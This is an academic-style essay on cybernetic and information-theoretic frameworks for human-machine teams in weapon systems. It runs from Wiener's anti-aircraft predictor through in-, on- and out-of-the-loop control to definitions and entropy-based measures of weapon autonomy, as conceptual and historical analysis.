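# Cybernetic and information-theoretic frameworks for human-machine teams in military systems

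## Feedback, information and responsibility: the basic ideas

Cybernetics is the study of control by feedback in machines, living things and systems that combine the two. Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty and how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Both took shape in the 1940s, and cybernetics grew directly out of research on anti-aircraft guns. Researchers have since applied them to military systems in which people and machines share the work of finding, choosing and attacking targets.

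The two theories suit such systems because they describe a person and a machine in the same units. A soldier turning a handwheel and a motor turning a gun can both be treated as devices that receive a signal and, after a delay, send out another. An analyst can then ask how much each contributed to the result. It is much less clear how useful the answer is when the result is a death and someone must be held responsible.

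### The anti-aircraft predictor

From the winter of 1940, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, worked for the American government on how to aim anti-aircraft guns. A heavy shell took 20 seconds or more to reach a distant bomber. A plane flying at 100 metres a second covers two kilometres in 20 seconds, so the gunners had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived.

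The predictors then in use assumed that a plane would fly straight. They measured its position and velocity, multiplied the velocity by the shell's time of flight, and added the result to the position to find where to aim. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, explained why this went wrong even when the pilot meant to fly straight. Crews and instruments made small tracking errors, air currents pushed the plane about, and the multiplication enlarged every error. If a crew misjudges the velocity by three metres a second, the aim is off by 60 metres after 20 seconds, and Wiener counted a burst as a hit only within 40 yards (about 37 metres).

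A pilot under fire may turn on purpose, but only within limits, according to Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), the book that introduced the field to a wide public. Too sharp a turn makes the pilot black out or breaks up the plane, the control surfaces take time to change its path, and a frightened pilot tends to fall back on trained habits. The plane's recent path therefore narrows down where it is likely to go next, which made prediction worth trying.

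Wiener and Bigelow began with circuits that extrapolated smooth curves very closely. These overshot wildly whenever the course changed direction, and the better a circuit did on the smooth parts, the worse it overshot at the corners. They turned to statistics instead. Write $X_n$ for one coordinate of the plane's position at second $n$. The predictor estimated the position 20 seconds later as a weighted sum of the last eleven readings:

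$$\hat{X}_{n+20} = w_0X_n + w_1X_{n-1} + \dots + w_{10}X_{n-10}$$

Wiener computed the weights from a recorded flight, choosing those that minimized the average squared distance between predicted and actual positions. The rival "memory-point" method extended a straight line through the present position and the position ten seconds earlier, which gives $\hat{X}_{n+20} = X_n + 2(X_n - X_{n-10})$.

The predictor also had to correct its own errors. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a history of control engineering, describes a network that kept comparing the plane's path with earlier predictions and settled on predictions that made the error small. In a letter of January 1943, Wiener described a cruder scheme that shows the principle. It predicts along a straight line, measures how far the plane is from the predicted position, and shifts the next prediction to compensate. If the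 last prediction was 50 metres too far to the left, the next one moves 50 metres to the right. Wiener refined this scheme by correcting for a statistical estimate of the error rather than for the error just observed.

In laboratory tests, an operator stood in for the pilot. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and the operator chased it with a second spot, using a control that set the spot's speed rather than its position and deliberately misled the operator's sense of hand movement. As intended, nobody could follow the light accurately, and the operator's wandering produced curves rather like an aeroplane's track. The circuit predicted these curves well. Mindell reports that George Stibitz, who supervised the project for the government and tried the device in July 1942, recalled "the feeling of having my mind read".

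Results on real flights were worse. On the flight that had supplied the weights, the statistical method scored 43 hits against 41 for the memory-point method. On a second flight it scored 48 against 53. Wiener concluded that it brought no "practical improvement", and the project ended in January 1943. Yet the average squared error had fallen on the first flight and, slightly, on the second. Wiener had used squared error as a substitute for hits because there was no mathematics for maximising hits, whereas squared error could be minimised with existing methods. He knew this was a weakness, because a shell that bursts 100 yards from a plane is as wasted as one that bursts a mile away. A measure can improve without any improvement in what it stands for, and anyone who tries to infer responsibility from a number runs the same risk.

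This work described the gunner, pilot and gun in the same terms for practical reasons. Crew members pointed the guns and followed the target, so Wiener argued that a designer who wanted to calculate the behavior of the whole apparatus had to include their characteristics in the mathematics along with those of the motors. People on the ground could observe only the plane's motion, not the pilot. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) discusses a plane that rocks from side to side every two seconds. The rocking may come from a design flaw, a clumsy pilot or a gusty wind, but the cause makes no difference to the prediction of the plane's motion. Likewise, a single account of the system's response time included both the gunner's delay in reacting and the gun's delay in turning.

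Others had this idea too, and Wiener was not the first. In a May 1941 letter that Mindell quotes, the engineer Harold Hazen urged studying the human being "as a servo", a device that corrects its own position by measuring its error. A year later, E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories described the whole feedback loop for a soldier tracking a plane through a telescope. The eye and brain detect a gap between the cross-hairs and the target, the muscles amplify that signal, and a handwheel and gears turn the telescope, which narrows the gap.

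### Feedback and open-loop control

Ferrell's circuit is a feedback loop. A household thermostat, which Wiener used as an illustration, is a simpler one. It measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating up or down, then measures again as the room warms or cools. The controller is the part that makes the comparison and chooses the next action. The feedback loop is the whole path from an action to its result and, through a measurement, back to the next action. Engineers call the feedback negative when it acts to reduce the error, which here is the difference between the room's temperature and the setting. Open-loop control leaves out the measurement. A heater on a timer, for example, runs from six until eight whatever the room's temperature.

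A little algebra shows what the loop buys. Suppose a machine multiplies whatever signal it receives by $A$, and suppose that the signal it receives is the command $X$ minus its own output. Then

$$\text{output} = A\,(X - \text{output}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{output} = \frac{A}{1+A}\,X$$

With $A = 100$, the output is 0.990 of the command. If friction halves $A$ to 50, the output is still 0.980 of the command. Without feedback, halving $A$ would halve the output. Feedback therefore lets a ship's steering engine hold the rudder where the wheel puts it, in heavy water or in calm. But if a correction is too strong or comes too late, the system overshoots, corrects the overshoot too hard, and swings more and more widely. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether anything similar happened in people, and he named a known condition, often the result of damage to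 the cerebellum, in which the hand of a patient reaching for a cigarette swings past it, back, and past it again.

People can be links in feedback loops. *Cybernetics* gives the example of a railway signalman, who pulls levers that set distant signals and switches. Because a switch may have frozen or snow may have bent a signal arm, each one reports its actual state back to the signal box, and the signalman must act on that report rather than on the order he gave. Wiener adds that the signalman is "not altogether a free agent", because interlocks between the levers rule out some of the more disastrous combinations. Somebody else has therefore decided in advance what the signalman can do, and much of the argument about weapons concerns operators in the same position.

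The distinction between closed and open loops also applies to weapons. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined feedback in the narrow sense as control "by the margin of error" between an object's present state and its goal. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a gun does not, because reaching a goal is not part of how a gun works. The soldiers and instruments that aim an ordinary anti-aircraft gun form a closed loop, but the shell's flight is open-loop because nothing corrects it after it leaves the barrel. The gunners needed prediction because they lost control of the shell 20 seconds before it could reach the target.

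On this basis Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo purposeful, and held that the same method of analysis works for machines and organisms. The predictor had failed, but Pickering notes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it had led Wiener to this account of purpose. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition was so broad that it excluded nothing. Najafi and Galison recount one of the test cases, a roulette wheel with a lead weight on its rim. Wiener and a colleague were willing to call the wheel purposeful, though they distinguished its passive motion from the active behaviour of a guided missile. The broad definition does no harm when predicting where something will go, but it matters a good deal when assigning blame. Blame normally depends on what someone knew and intended, and the method is general because it leaves out such states of mind.

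### Entropy and mutual information

A feedback loop carries information. A thermometer is useful only because the temperature might have been different, and Wiener pointed out that a message with only one possible content is not worth sending. His unit of information was the bit, a single choice between two equally probable alternatives. Several people, including Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, arrived at this idea at about the same time.

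The entropy of a variable $X$ is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that $X$ takes the value $x$. If an object on a screen is equally likely to be a target or not, the entropy is 1 bit. If it has only a 1% chance of being a target, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits, because an observer who always answers "not a target" will seldom be wrong.

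Now let $Y$ be a second variable, such as the label that a piece of software attaches to the object. The conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known:

$$H(X|Y) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 p(x|y)$$

In this formula $p(x,y)$ is the probability that both values occur together, and $p(x|y)$ is the probability of $x$ given $y$. Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and the uncertainty after:

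$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

Take 100 objects, of which 50 are targets, and a classifier that gets 90% of each kind right. It labels 45 of the targets correctly and misses 5; it labels 45 of the other objects correctly and wrongly marks 5 as targets. Whichever label comes up, it is right nine times in ten. The entropy before the label is 1 bit, and afterwards

$$H(X|Y) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469$$

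so $I(X;Y) \approx 0.53$ bits. A classifier that is right 90% of the time supplies little more than half of the information at stake. The figure looks low only because 90% sounds like nine-tenths of the job. A coin toss already gets 50% right and supplies no information at all, and a person who reads the label still faces one error in ten without knowing which labels are the wrong ones.

Mutual information measures how closely two things are related, whether or not that relationship is used well. A classifier that is always wrong also supplies 1 bit, since anyone who knows this can reverse its labels. The measure does not weigh consequences, so the 5 missed targets and the 5 objects wrongly marked as targets count equally, although the second group might be five families in cars.

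The same terms can describe why the predictor failed. Wiener was convinced that the main cause was that the plane could change its flight pattern while the shell was in the air, though he was not certain how much poor tracking or the use of only ten seconds of the plane's past contributed. The mutual information between the recent track and the position 20 seconds later was small, so even a better apparatus could not have extracted enough information from that track to predict the position accurately.

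### Teams, weapons and the steps to an attack

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines whose actions depend on each other in pursuing a shared task. Wiener's gun crews and their predictors formed such a team. A present-day example is the crew of a Patriot battery, an American air-defence system, working with its radar and computers. The machines track and classify whatever is flying towards the battery, and an operator supervises them. An operator here is the person who can approve, refuse or stop an attack.

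An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, point out that missile-defence systems and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, already do this. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches for enemy radar emissions and dives onto their source.

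A decision-support system is software that classifies or recommends targets while a person formally decides. According to a 2024 report in the magazine +972, the Israeli army used one such system, Lavender, to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, and officers then approved strikes on them. The army describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

All three kinds of system work through roughly the same steps. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quotes a list of these steps from the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of autonomous weapons. Selecting a target means searching for or detecting it, identifying it and tracking it, and attacking means intercepting it or using force against it. Detection establishes that something is there, and identification determines what it is. Tracking follows the object so that the weapon strikes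 the same one that someone identified earlier.

The Red Cross list does not separately name the decision to use force, which comes between tracking and attack. This decision is easier to see in the four functions that Douer and Meyer adopt from earlier research on automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. Harpy performs all four after launch. Lavender, as +972 described it, did the analysis, and people made the decisions, but about a list that the analysis had produced. The Red Cross list and the four functions both end with the attack. A feedback loop also requires someone or something to observe what the attack did and use the observation to correct the next one.

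### Four senses of responsibility

Douer and Meyer distinguish four meanings of "responsibility". If an operator approves a strike on a van that software has labelled a military vehicle, and the van turns out to be carrying a family, whether the operator is responsible depends on which meaning is used.

Role responsibility consists of assigned duties, such as the operator's duty to check the label before approving the strike. Causal responsibility is the contribution the operator's action made to the outcome, regardless of blame or duty. Legal responsibility is liability to punishment or to paying compensation. Moral responsibility concerns whether the operator deserves blame, which depends on what the operator knew and intended and whether they could have acted differently.

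A person can have a duty to prevent harm but little influence over whether it happens. An operator may have to check every label without any independent way to do so, because everything the operator knows about the van has come through the same software. Douer and Meyer ask whether a person who acts on such an indication should answer for the harm that follows, and observe that the law may place full responsibility on someone who contributed very little. The opposite worry is the responsibility gap, where no person seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible for a harm. Speed can reduce a person's influence while the duty remains, as Wiener later warned when he wrote about machines that act faster than people can correct them. Many participants in the diplomatic debate call for "meaningful human control", which means that people keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough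 influence over it, to answer for its use.

Entropy and feedback bear most directly on causal responsibility because they describe how one thing depends on another, but they don't describe duties or intentions. Courts and people making everyday moral judgements usually start with what a person's action changed, so a sound measure of that contribution would also be evidence in disputes about legal and moral responsibility. If several people and machines each supply part of a decision to kill, what can we learn about whose decision it was by measuring information and control?

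## What it means for a human to be in, on or out of the loop

Military writing usually describes a person's role in an attack with three phrases. A person "in the loop" must act before the weapon can fire. A person "on the loop" watches the weapon and can stop it. When people are "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets with nobody supervising it at the time. These phrases are more useful as names for control structures than as degrees of closeness to the machine. The structures differ in what the person senses, what the person can change, and what happens if the person does nothing.

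The Super aEgis II, a gun turret from the South Korean company DODAAM, can work with a human in, on or out of the loop. Its cameras can detect a human-sized target at three kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night, but it cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), DODAAM originally designed the turret to carry out every step by itself. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company gave it three modes.

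| Mode | What the operator senses | What the operator can change | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The turret's alert and camera picture | Whether it fires, by entering a password and then giving the command | It does not fire |
| On the loop | The same alert and picture | Whether it goes on, by overriding it | It fires |
| Out of the loop | Nothing at the time | Nothing at the time | It fires |

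DODAAM said that all its customers had set the turret to in-the-loop mode.

Being "in" the loop differs from being "on" it mainly in what the machine does when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose a turret proposes 100 shots, 80 at attackers and 20 at people who pose no threat. The operator judges correctly whenever they respond, but fails to respond to one proposal in ten of each kind. An operator in the loop approves 72 shots at attackers and refuses 18 at harmless people. The turret holds fire on the other ten proposals, so eight attackers get through. An operator on the loop vetoes the same 18 shots, but the turret fires on all ten unanswered proposals and hits two harmless people. If the operator always responded, the two arrangements would produce identical results, so a person can have the same causal share in the outcome under either one.

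Designers also have to decide what a system does when it loses contact with its operator. Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down rockets and missiles aimed at armoured vehicles, works too fast for anyone to approve its shots. But according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, published details suggest that on an unmanned vehicle it shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator. If its designers had let it keep firing instead, the operator's role would have looked the same while the link worked.

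### Supervisory control

A soldier who tracks a plane with a handwheel closes a single loop. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied what changes when a computer comes between the person and the thing under control. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a computer sends commands to the machinery, receives measurements from it and corrects its commands. In the outer loop, a person gives the computer goals and receives reports on its progress. Sheridan called this arrangement supervisory control.

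The supervisor has six tasks. In an air-defence battery, for example, the crew plan what to defend and instruct the computer, such as by setting which kinds of object it may fire at. They monitor what it does, and they try to notice when it fails or finishes. They intervene in an emergency by taking manual control or reprogramming it, and they learn from experience. Planning and instructing come before the battery has detected anything, so a supervisor who never touches the controls during an attack may still have influenced how the battery responds.

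The outer loop usually carries less information than the inner one. Sheridan often found a gap between the computer that interacts with the supervisor and the computers that run the machinery, because the connection was slow or one station had to share its time among many machines. The supervisor therefore works from a summary. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) argues that turning an active controller into a passive monitor can be a poor design choice, especially when society still holds that person responsible for what the system does.

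### Four stages, each with its own level of automation

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ in whether it reports to the person afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person. The line between "in" and "on" the loop falls between levels 5 and 6.

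A system can automate some parts of a task and leave others to people, so a single number cannot describe its level of automation. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore gave a separate level to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Douer and Meyer later adopted the same four functions.

Two people can both be "in the loop" while relying on software to different degrees. A gunner looks through a sight, recognises a tank, decides to shoot and pulls the trigger. An officer reads on a screen that software has classified a distant vehicle as a missile launcher, and presses "approve". Neither weapon fires without a human command, so both systems have a low level of automation at the third stage. But software has done nearly all of the first two stages for the officer, who is choosing between options that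 the software has defined.

The order in which the officer sees the picture and the software's label also matters, although it would not change the four levels. An officer who studies the picture first can form a separate opinion and compare it with the label, whereas seeing the label first may affect what the officer looks for.

### Control loops and information loops

In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping them informed, normally without expecting them to do anything. Engineers use the phrase for a control loop, in which the person's response can alter the outcome. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who write about AI have conflated the control loop with an information loop, which only keeps someone aware of what is happening.

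A person is in a control loop, rather than only an information loop, if a different response from that person would have changed something else. A commander who receives a message after every strike is in an information loop, but is in a control loop if a reply can stop the next strike. An operator with a stop button is in a control loop only if the button works and there is time to press it.

Wilson and colleagues go further and argue that a loop is a poor metaphor for decision systems. They trace it to robotics, particularly Sheridan's diagrams, in which measurements travel from the sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to the motors. In a decision system, information arrives from many places and the decision does not routinely go back to them, so someone who reviews a recommendation at the end is part of a one-way process. Calling this person "in the loop" suggests a capacity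 for correction that may not exist. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

The label can also have legal value. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in European data law apply only when a decision rests solely on automated processing, so an organisation has a reason to mention a human even if that person does little. They also cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and tended to occur when the AI alone was better than the person alone. This undermines any claim that adding a reviewer automatically improves decisions. A reviewer might still be worth having in a weapon system, because a person who slightly lowers average accuracy might stop a few disastrous attacks.

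The argument about the missing return path holds for many systems, but not all. Sheridan had already distinguished computer advice from supervisory control in 1984, and he did not count medical diagnosis programs as the latter. But in his diagram of a person with a decision aid, the person acts on the world and sees what happens, while the aid sits to one side and answers questions. A doctor who follows a program's advice, watches how the patient responds and changes the treatment closes a loop through the patient. A targeting officer who learns what each strike hit before approving the next one also closes a loop. The loop is missing when the results don't reach the person who decides, which depends as much on how the organisation works as on its software.

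Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, defend loops as a description of people working with AI. In their model, the person and the machine each take in information, compare it with a goal and act to reduce the difference, and the two loops can connect at any of these points. In their example, software with access to health records predicts what an emergency ward will need, while a nurse knows that a patient who doesn't speak the local language will need more staff time. Schrills and Franke say their framework still needs testing, and they too object to treating the human in the loop as a fixed checkpoint. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Loop language is accurate when an analyst can say what gets measured, who compares it with what goal, and which later action can change as a result.

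Wilson and colleagues make one exception, for software that learns from people's corrections. If an analyst rejects a recommendation and the developers use the rejection to retrain the classifier, information returns to the classifier and changes its later behaviour. But this loop is meant to improve the classifier, and it gives nobody oversight of a recommendation that another analyst approved a minute earlier.

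### Boyd's cycle

Military planners often mean a different loop, the OODA loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned military theorist, described combat as this cycle. A pilot sees an enemy plane begin a turn, works out what the turn means, chooses a response and carries it out. The response changes the situation, so the pilot observes again.

Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a feedback loop in the broad sense, and he drew on cybernetics in developing it. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) distinguishes the popular version, with four steps in a circle, from the fuller version that Boyd presented in 1995. Orientation matters most in the fuller version. It includes a person's culture and past experience as well as new information, and it affects what the person notices.

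Unlike a thermostat, Boyd's cycle has no fixed setting and no error that can be measured in degrees or metres. Each pass can change the orientation that guides the next, as if a thermostat could change its own setting and start measuring humidity as well. The opponent is also running a cycle and trying to mislead the other side. For these reasons, nobody can put numbers into Boyd's diagram and calculate whether the system will settle or overshoot, as an engineer can with a gun mount.

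Critics have called the cycle unoriginal, impossible to falsify and too focused on speed. Some accept it for air combat but see little use for it in a civil war or a nuclear crisis. Its defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders adapt. That is a reasonable defence, but an analogy can't show that the side with the faster cycle will win.

Armed forces have nevertheless taken from it an emphasis on speed. Johnson describes an American plan from 2022 to use AI to gather and interpret information so that decisions come faster than the enemy's, and a prediction in the Chinese army's newspaper that AI will automate the whole cycle. Johnson argues that this would sacrifice orientation, because software trained on past data does not understand the political and ethical setting of a war and fails when an enemy does something new. As an example of what a person can add, Johnson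 cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rejected an automated warning of a missile attack. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for a missile.

Johnson argues from military theory rather than experiments, and was writing about the single-purpose systems of 2022. Johnson's general claim that machines cannot deal with new problems has not held up well since then. Two other parts of the argument do not depend on how capable the software is.

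Boyd thought that small units should run through the decision cycle quickly, but within the slower rhythm of the headquarters above them, or the whole force would lose cohesion. This resembles Sheridan's inner and outer loops. If software speeds up the inner loop until headquarters can no longer absorb the reports, the inner loop can still correct its own errors, but there is no one to correct its goals. Johnson also fears that generals with live video will be tempted to take over small decisions, depriving junior officers of the experience they need when communications fail.

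The other part concerns the "decide" step. Johnson asks how much more human agency there is when a person decides using data that algorithms have selected and interpreted than when a machine carries out the decision alone. If software observes and orients, the person who then decides has adopted the software's view of the situation, perhaps without noticing. Studies that Johnson cites found that people defer to machines more when they are stressed and short of time, and a faster cycle creates both conditions.

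### Four weapons and their loops

A ship's close-in gun is the last defence against an incoming missile. In automatic mode, its radar measures the missile's speed and course, and its computer decides whether the missile is a threat and opens fire. The American Phalanx gun also tracks its own shells by radar and shifts its aim to bring them closer to the missile, which closes the machine's loop. Wiener's gunners had no such correction. The operator sees a display and can order the gun to stop, which by the usual definition puts the operator on the loop. But an engagement may be over in seconds, so the operator may have no real chance to stop the first burst, even with ample time to switch the gun off before a second missile or an airliner comes within range. The operator is therefore on the loop over an afternoon but may be out of it during a single burst.

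A missile that nobody can recall or redirect after launch shows the split between person and machine most clearly. Write $y_t$ for what can be observed $t$ seconds after launch. The missile's steering command $m_t$ depends on current measurements, while the person's command $u$ depends only on what was known at the moment of launch:

$$m_t = g(y_t), \qquad u = f(y_0)$$

$g$ stands for the missile's steering program and $f$ for the person's judgement. If the target turns, $y_t$ changes and the missile turns too. If a ferry sails between the missile and its target after 30 seconds, $y_t$ also changes, but $u$ cannot. The weapon is therefore closed-loop for the machine but open-loop for the person. Live video from the missile's nose would not change this, because it would only put the person in an information loop. The person was still fully "in the loop" at launch, because the missile would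 not have launched without a command.

How much that command determined depends on the missile. Some lock on to a particular object before launch. Others, Boulanin and Verbruggen explain, fly towards a target beyond the line of sight and lock on when they get near it. For these, the person chooses a direction and a kind of radar or heat signature, and the missile's seeker picks out the object that matches. Many homing missiles can also receive new instructions in flight, which makes $u$ depend on later observations and closes the person's loop again.

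People set a loitering munition's area, flying time and target types in advance. Suppose it also sends back pictures and the operator can call off an attack. The operator is then on the loop, because the attack proceeds unless they stop it. Their loop is closed, but the only correction they can make is to stop the attack, and in the last moments of the dive an abort command will arrive too late. If the enemy jams the link, the munition follows the default its designers chose. If that default is to carry on, the operator is now out of the loop in mid-flight, even though the munition's hardware and orders have not changed.

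An analyst who approves names or places on a machine-made target list can refuse anything on it, but can't see what the software left off or which facts it discarded. Johnson quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who describes this kind of filtering as power over people's "cognitive intake". The software has this power even in what looks like the most secure of the four cases, where no strike happens without the analyst's approval and there may be hours to think.

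The analyst controls each strike but may not find out what it did. If reports of the results go only to the developers, who use them to adjust the software, the machine's side is closed-loop and the analyst's is open-loop, as with the missile. Suppose ten of the first fifty people on the list turn out to have been civilians. An analyst who isn't told will trust the software as much for the fifty-first name as for the first, when they could have demanded better evidence.

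## What makes a weapon autonomous, and where the system's boundary lies

"In", "on" and "out of the loop" describe a person's position in relation to a weapon, while "autonomous" describes the weapon itself. Governments and campaigners usually call a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some researchers in information theory instead call a system autonomous to the extent that its next state depends on its own present state rather than on outside input. These definitions often conflict. A buried land mine is autonomous by the first definition because it attacks without anyone's intervention, but hardly by the second, because its behaviour depends on someone treading on it.

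### Autonomy as a function

In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) compare the definitions now in use. The most common is what they call the "standard" view, which the US Department of Defense uses and the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch largely share. "Demanding" definitions add further conditions. Lundgren and Wood discuss one that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2017 and has since softened, and one that the ethicists Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022. They also offer a base definition of their own.

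| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | What it takes in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without an operator | Land mines, missile interceptors, weapons under supervision | Read literally, a weapon that has broken down |
| UN expert group (2026), for lethal weapons only | It can identify, select and attack a target in a way that causes loss of life, without its operator intervening | Many weapons aimed only at objects, since falling debris can kill | Weapons that cannot kill |
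| British Ministry of Defence (2017) | It understands "higher-level intent and direction" | Few weapons, if any | Mines, interceptors, homing missiles |
| Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) | It is an artificial agent that changes its own internal states in pursuit of a goal and uses physical force | Weapons with or without human control | Jamming and cyber-attacks |
| Base definition (2026) | It is a machine that, if working properly, can identify, select and attack targets without human input at the time | Mechanical weapons and broken ones | Attack dogs and soldiers |

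Under the standard view, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it can do, not on how it works or how its owner uses it. A purely mechanical device can therefore qualify, and the Super aEgis II turret counts as autonomous although all its customers had set it to wait for a command. Read literally, the American wording also covers trained dogs and human soldiers, because they can select and attack targets. Lundgren and Wood add "machine-based" to exclude them and "if properly functioning" so that a drone remains subject to regulation when its camera fails.

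They mean this only as a base, to which a lawyer or engineer adds whatever the purpose requires, such as which functions the machine performs alone and whether it attacks people or objects. These details matter because software that tracks a vehicle after a person has identified it raises fewer worries than software that finds the vehicle for a person to track.

Strict definitions exclude mines, but they can also exclude nearly every other weapon. The British definition let the Ministry of Defence state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood object most strongly to definitions that require the ability to learn during use. Nobody can fully test a weapon in advance if it rewrites its own program in the field, so it would almost certainly fail the review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. A definition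 that required such learning would settle, by definition alone, whether autonomous weapons are lawful.

That is a good reason to leave learning out, but it is only a partial objection to Taddeo and Blanchard's definition. They wrote that an autonomous weapon "may also" be able to change the rules by which it moves from one state to the next, so that ability is optional. Any machine with a memory changes its own internal states, so many weapons that fit their definition could still pass a legal review.

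Philosophers also use "autonomy" for a person's capacity to make choices and be held responsible for them. Lundgren and Wood insist that machines only execute processes, so calling a mine autonomous does not imply that anyone could blame it. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, find it unclear in what sense these weapons are autonomous at all. They regard weapons wholly beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility, whereas the standard view covers mines and interceptors.

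### Measuring where behaviour comes from

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed a measure that they tried out on simple automata rather than weapons. Write $S_n$ for the state of a system at step $n$, and $E_n$ for the record of its surroundings up to then. In the form that Albantakis (2021) gives in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, autonomy is the difference between two conditional entropies:

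$$A = H(S_{n+1}\mid E_n) - H(S_{n+1}\mid S_n, E_n) = I(S_{n+1};S_n\mid E_n)$$

$H(S_{n+1}\mid E_n)$ is the uncertainty about the system's next state for an observer who knows only its surroundings. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls this quantity "non-heteronomy" because it is above zero only when the surroundings do not fully determine what the system does. The formula then subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the observer also knows the system's own state. A system scores highly only if its next state is hard to predict from its surroundings alone but much easier to predict when its current state is also known.

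The table applies the formula to some weapons. It assumes that $E_n$ covers only the present scene and that, where two outcomes are possible, they are equally likely.

| Weapon | $H(S_{n+1}\mid E_n)$ | $H(S_{n+1}\mid S_n,E_n)$ | $A$ in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed land mine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heat-seeking missile with two equally hot planes in view | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weapon that fires on a coin toss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
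| Drone that has learned to attack or ignore pickup trucks | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drone with a fixed classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An armed mine explodes if there is enough weight on its plate and otherwise does nothing, so an observer who can see the weight on the plate can predict what the mine will do. Judged by its function, the mine is autonomous under the standard view. It is less clear whether it is autonomous under the base definition, because a pressure plate that cannot tell a soldier from a child hardly "identifies" a target.

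The missile has already locked on to one of the two planes and keeps following it. The missile's memory shows which one, but the scene alone doesn't, and this accounts for the missile's 1 bit. Under a functional definition, whether the missile is autonomous depends on who chose the plane. If the gunner locked the missile on before launch, a person selected the target and the missile only pursued it.

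The learning drone has changed how it treats pickup trucks after earlier flights, so the current picture of a pickup doesn't determine what it will do. The other drone's makers fixed its classifier before delivery, and it responds only to the picture in front of it. It scores zero on the information measure because its rule never varies. Both drones find and attack trucks without human intervention, so both are autonomous weapons by function. This is a serious objection to using the information measure as a legal definition, since a drone could kill a hundred people on its own and still score zero.

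### Why unpredictability is not autonomy

A weapon that fires on a coin toss is unpredictable, but it scores zero because knowing its internal state does not reduce the uncertainty about whether it will fire. Similarly, we would not say that people think for themselves if they changed their opinions whenever a coin came up tails. A gun that fires every other minute by an internal clock scores 1 bit, even though it is perfectly regular. An observer who cannot see the clock also faces 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the gun will fire in a given minute, but seeing the clock removes it.

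A weapon that scores zero can also surprise its operator. The drone with the fixed classifier might mistake a shadow for a tank for reasons nobody anticipated. Such surprises matter legally whatever their source, because the protocol forbids attacks with weapons that a soldier cannot direct at a specific military objective. The coin-toss weapon would fall under that ban, but it would not be autonomous on either definition unless it also selected a target.

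An exception arises if a software random-number generator, which computes each number from one stored in memory, replaces the weapon's coin. An observer who can read the memory can then predict every shot, so $A$ rises from 0 to 1 bit, although the operator would notice no difference.

### What the measure depends on

The score depends as much on the length of the record as on the machine. If the analyst's record of the missile's surroundings goes back to launch and shows which plane the gunner chose, the missile's memory adds no information and its score falls from 1 bit to zero. The drone's score also falls to zero if the record includes every flight from which it learned. As Albantakis notes, the subtracted entropy is zero for any machine that follows fixed rules without chance, so its score is the uncertainty that remains given the record. With a complete record and a known starting state,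 every such machine scores zero.

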